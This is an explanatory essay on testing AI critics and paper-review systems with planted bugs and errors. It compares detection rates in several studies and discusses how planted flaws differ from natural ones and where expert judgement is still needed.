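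For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. AI critics found substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

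The same study shows that people can agree more easily on narrow questions. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which critique was better overall. They agreed more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of the bug.

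### Planted errors in research papers

In newer experiments, researchers mostly plant errors in research papers and test AI systems without human reviewers. In an early one, Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made some of the errors subtler by deleting important information. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors in the revised set, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

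Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in papers from AI conferences. Their best system found more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims, and a smaller share of those in minor details. An AI judge decided whether a review had identified the contradiction, and in a separate check it recognised only 86.8% of correct detections. If it missed the same share in the main test and accepted no false detections, a measured rate of 70% would mean that the system had found about 81%. Scoring a review against a planted error therefore still requires a judgment about whether the review identified it.

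### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error can be easier to find than a natural one because planting it may make the paper inconsistent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes changing a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper's abstract or introduction to 2.5× while the results still report 2.25×. A careful reader can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the subject. If the researchers had measured the speed incorrectly, the same wrong number might appear throughout the paper, with no mismatch to spot.

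Teo and colleagues also tested their system on real errors in withdrawn papers. It found 16% of them when its comment had to match the stated reason for withdrawal exactly, and 26% when a similar concern was enough. The drop from over 70% is large, but the papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning. Some authors gave only vague reasons for withdrawing. Their authors had also missed these errors at least once, so the errors may be harder to find than most natural ones.

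McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs they planted were harder for people to catch than natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. But a person had already caught those natural bugs, and bugs that nobody had noticed might be harder still. Training on planted bugs also led the AI critic to overlook types of error that were rare among them.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers knew the answer from automated tests, and the incorrect solutions contained the AI's own mistakes. AI critiques did not significantly help people choose, probably because the critiques missed those mistakes.

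### Finding flaws and judging quality

Scoring a judge only on how many planted errors it finds rewards long lists of complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a planted bug, but also more likely to include false or trivial problems. The version of GPT-5.5 that found 71 of the errors in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. Checking them would require experts, because a comment on an unaltered passage might have identified a real mistake in the original paper.

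Judges may also notice different things when told to look for errors. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, reports that Liu and Shah found language models were poor at finding flaws when reviewing a whole paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors. A non-expert who finds a wrong total in a test might overlook it when asked to choose the better report.

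If a planted error clearly makes a report worse, researchers know that the original is better overall than the altered copy, and they can test whether a judge prefers it. They can't use this method to find out whether a report built around a forecast is better than one built around customer groups.

### What still needs expert opinion

Rubrics cover the parts of quality that someone can list in advance and a reader can check, such as whether a report tests its assumptions. Planted errors measure how well a judge notices particular kinds of flaw. Experts still have to decide whether the rubric leaves out something important, how serious an unexpected flaw is, and how to weigh one report's strengths against another's. When the right weights depend on what the intended reader needs, that reader may be better able to set them than an expert.

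Researchers can reduce disagreement between experts by specifying the report's intended reader before anyone writes a rubric. They can also have two experts choose and weight the criteria separately. If both rubrics favour the same report in a pair, researchers can score an assisted judge on that pair without choosing between the experts' standards. If the rubrics favour different reports, scoring her verdict would only show which expert's priorities she shared, so it would be better to report those pairs separately.
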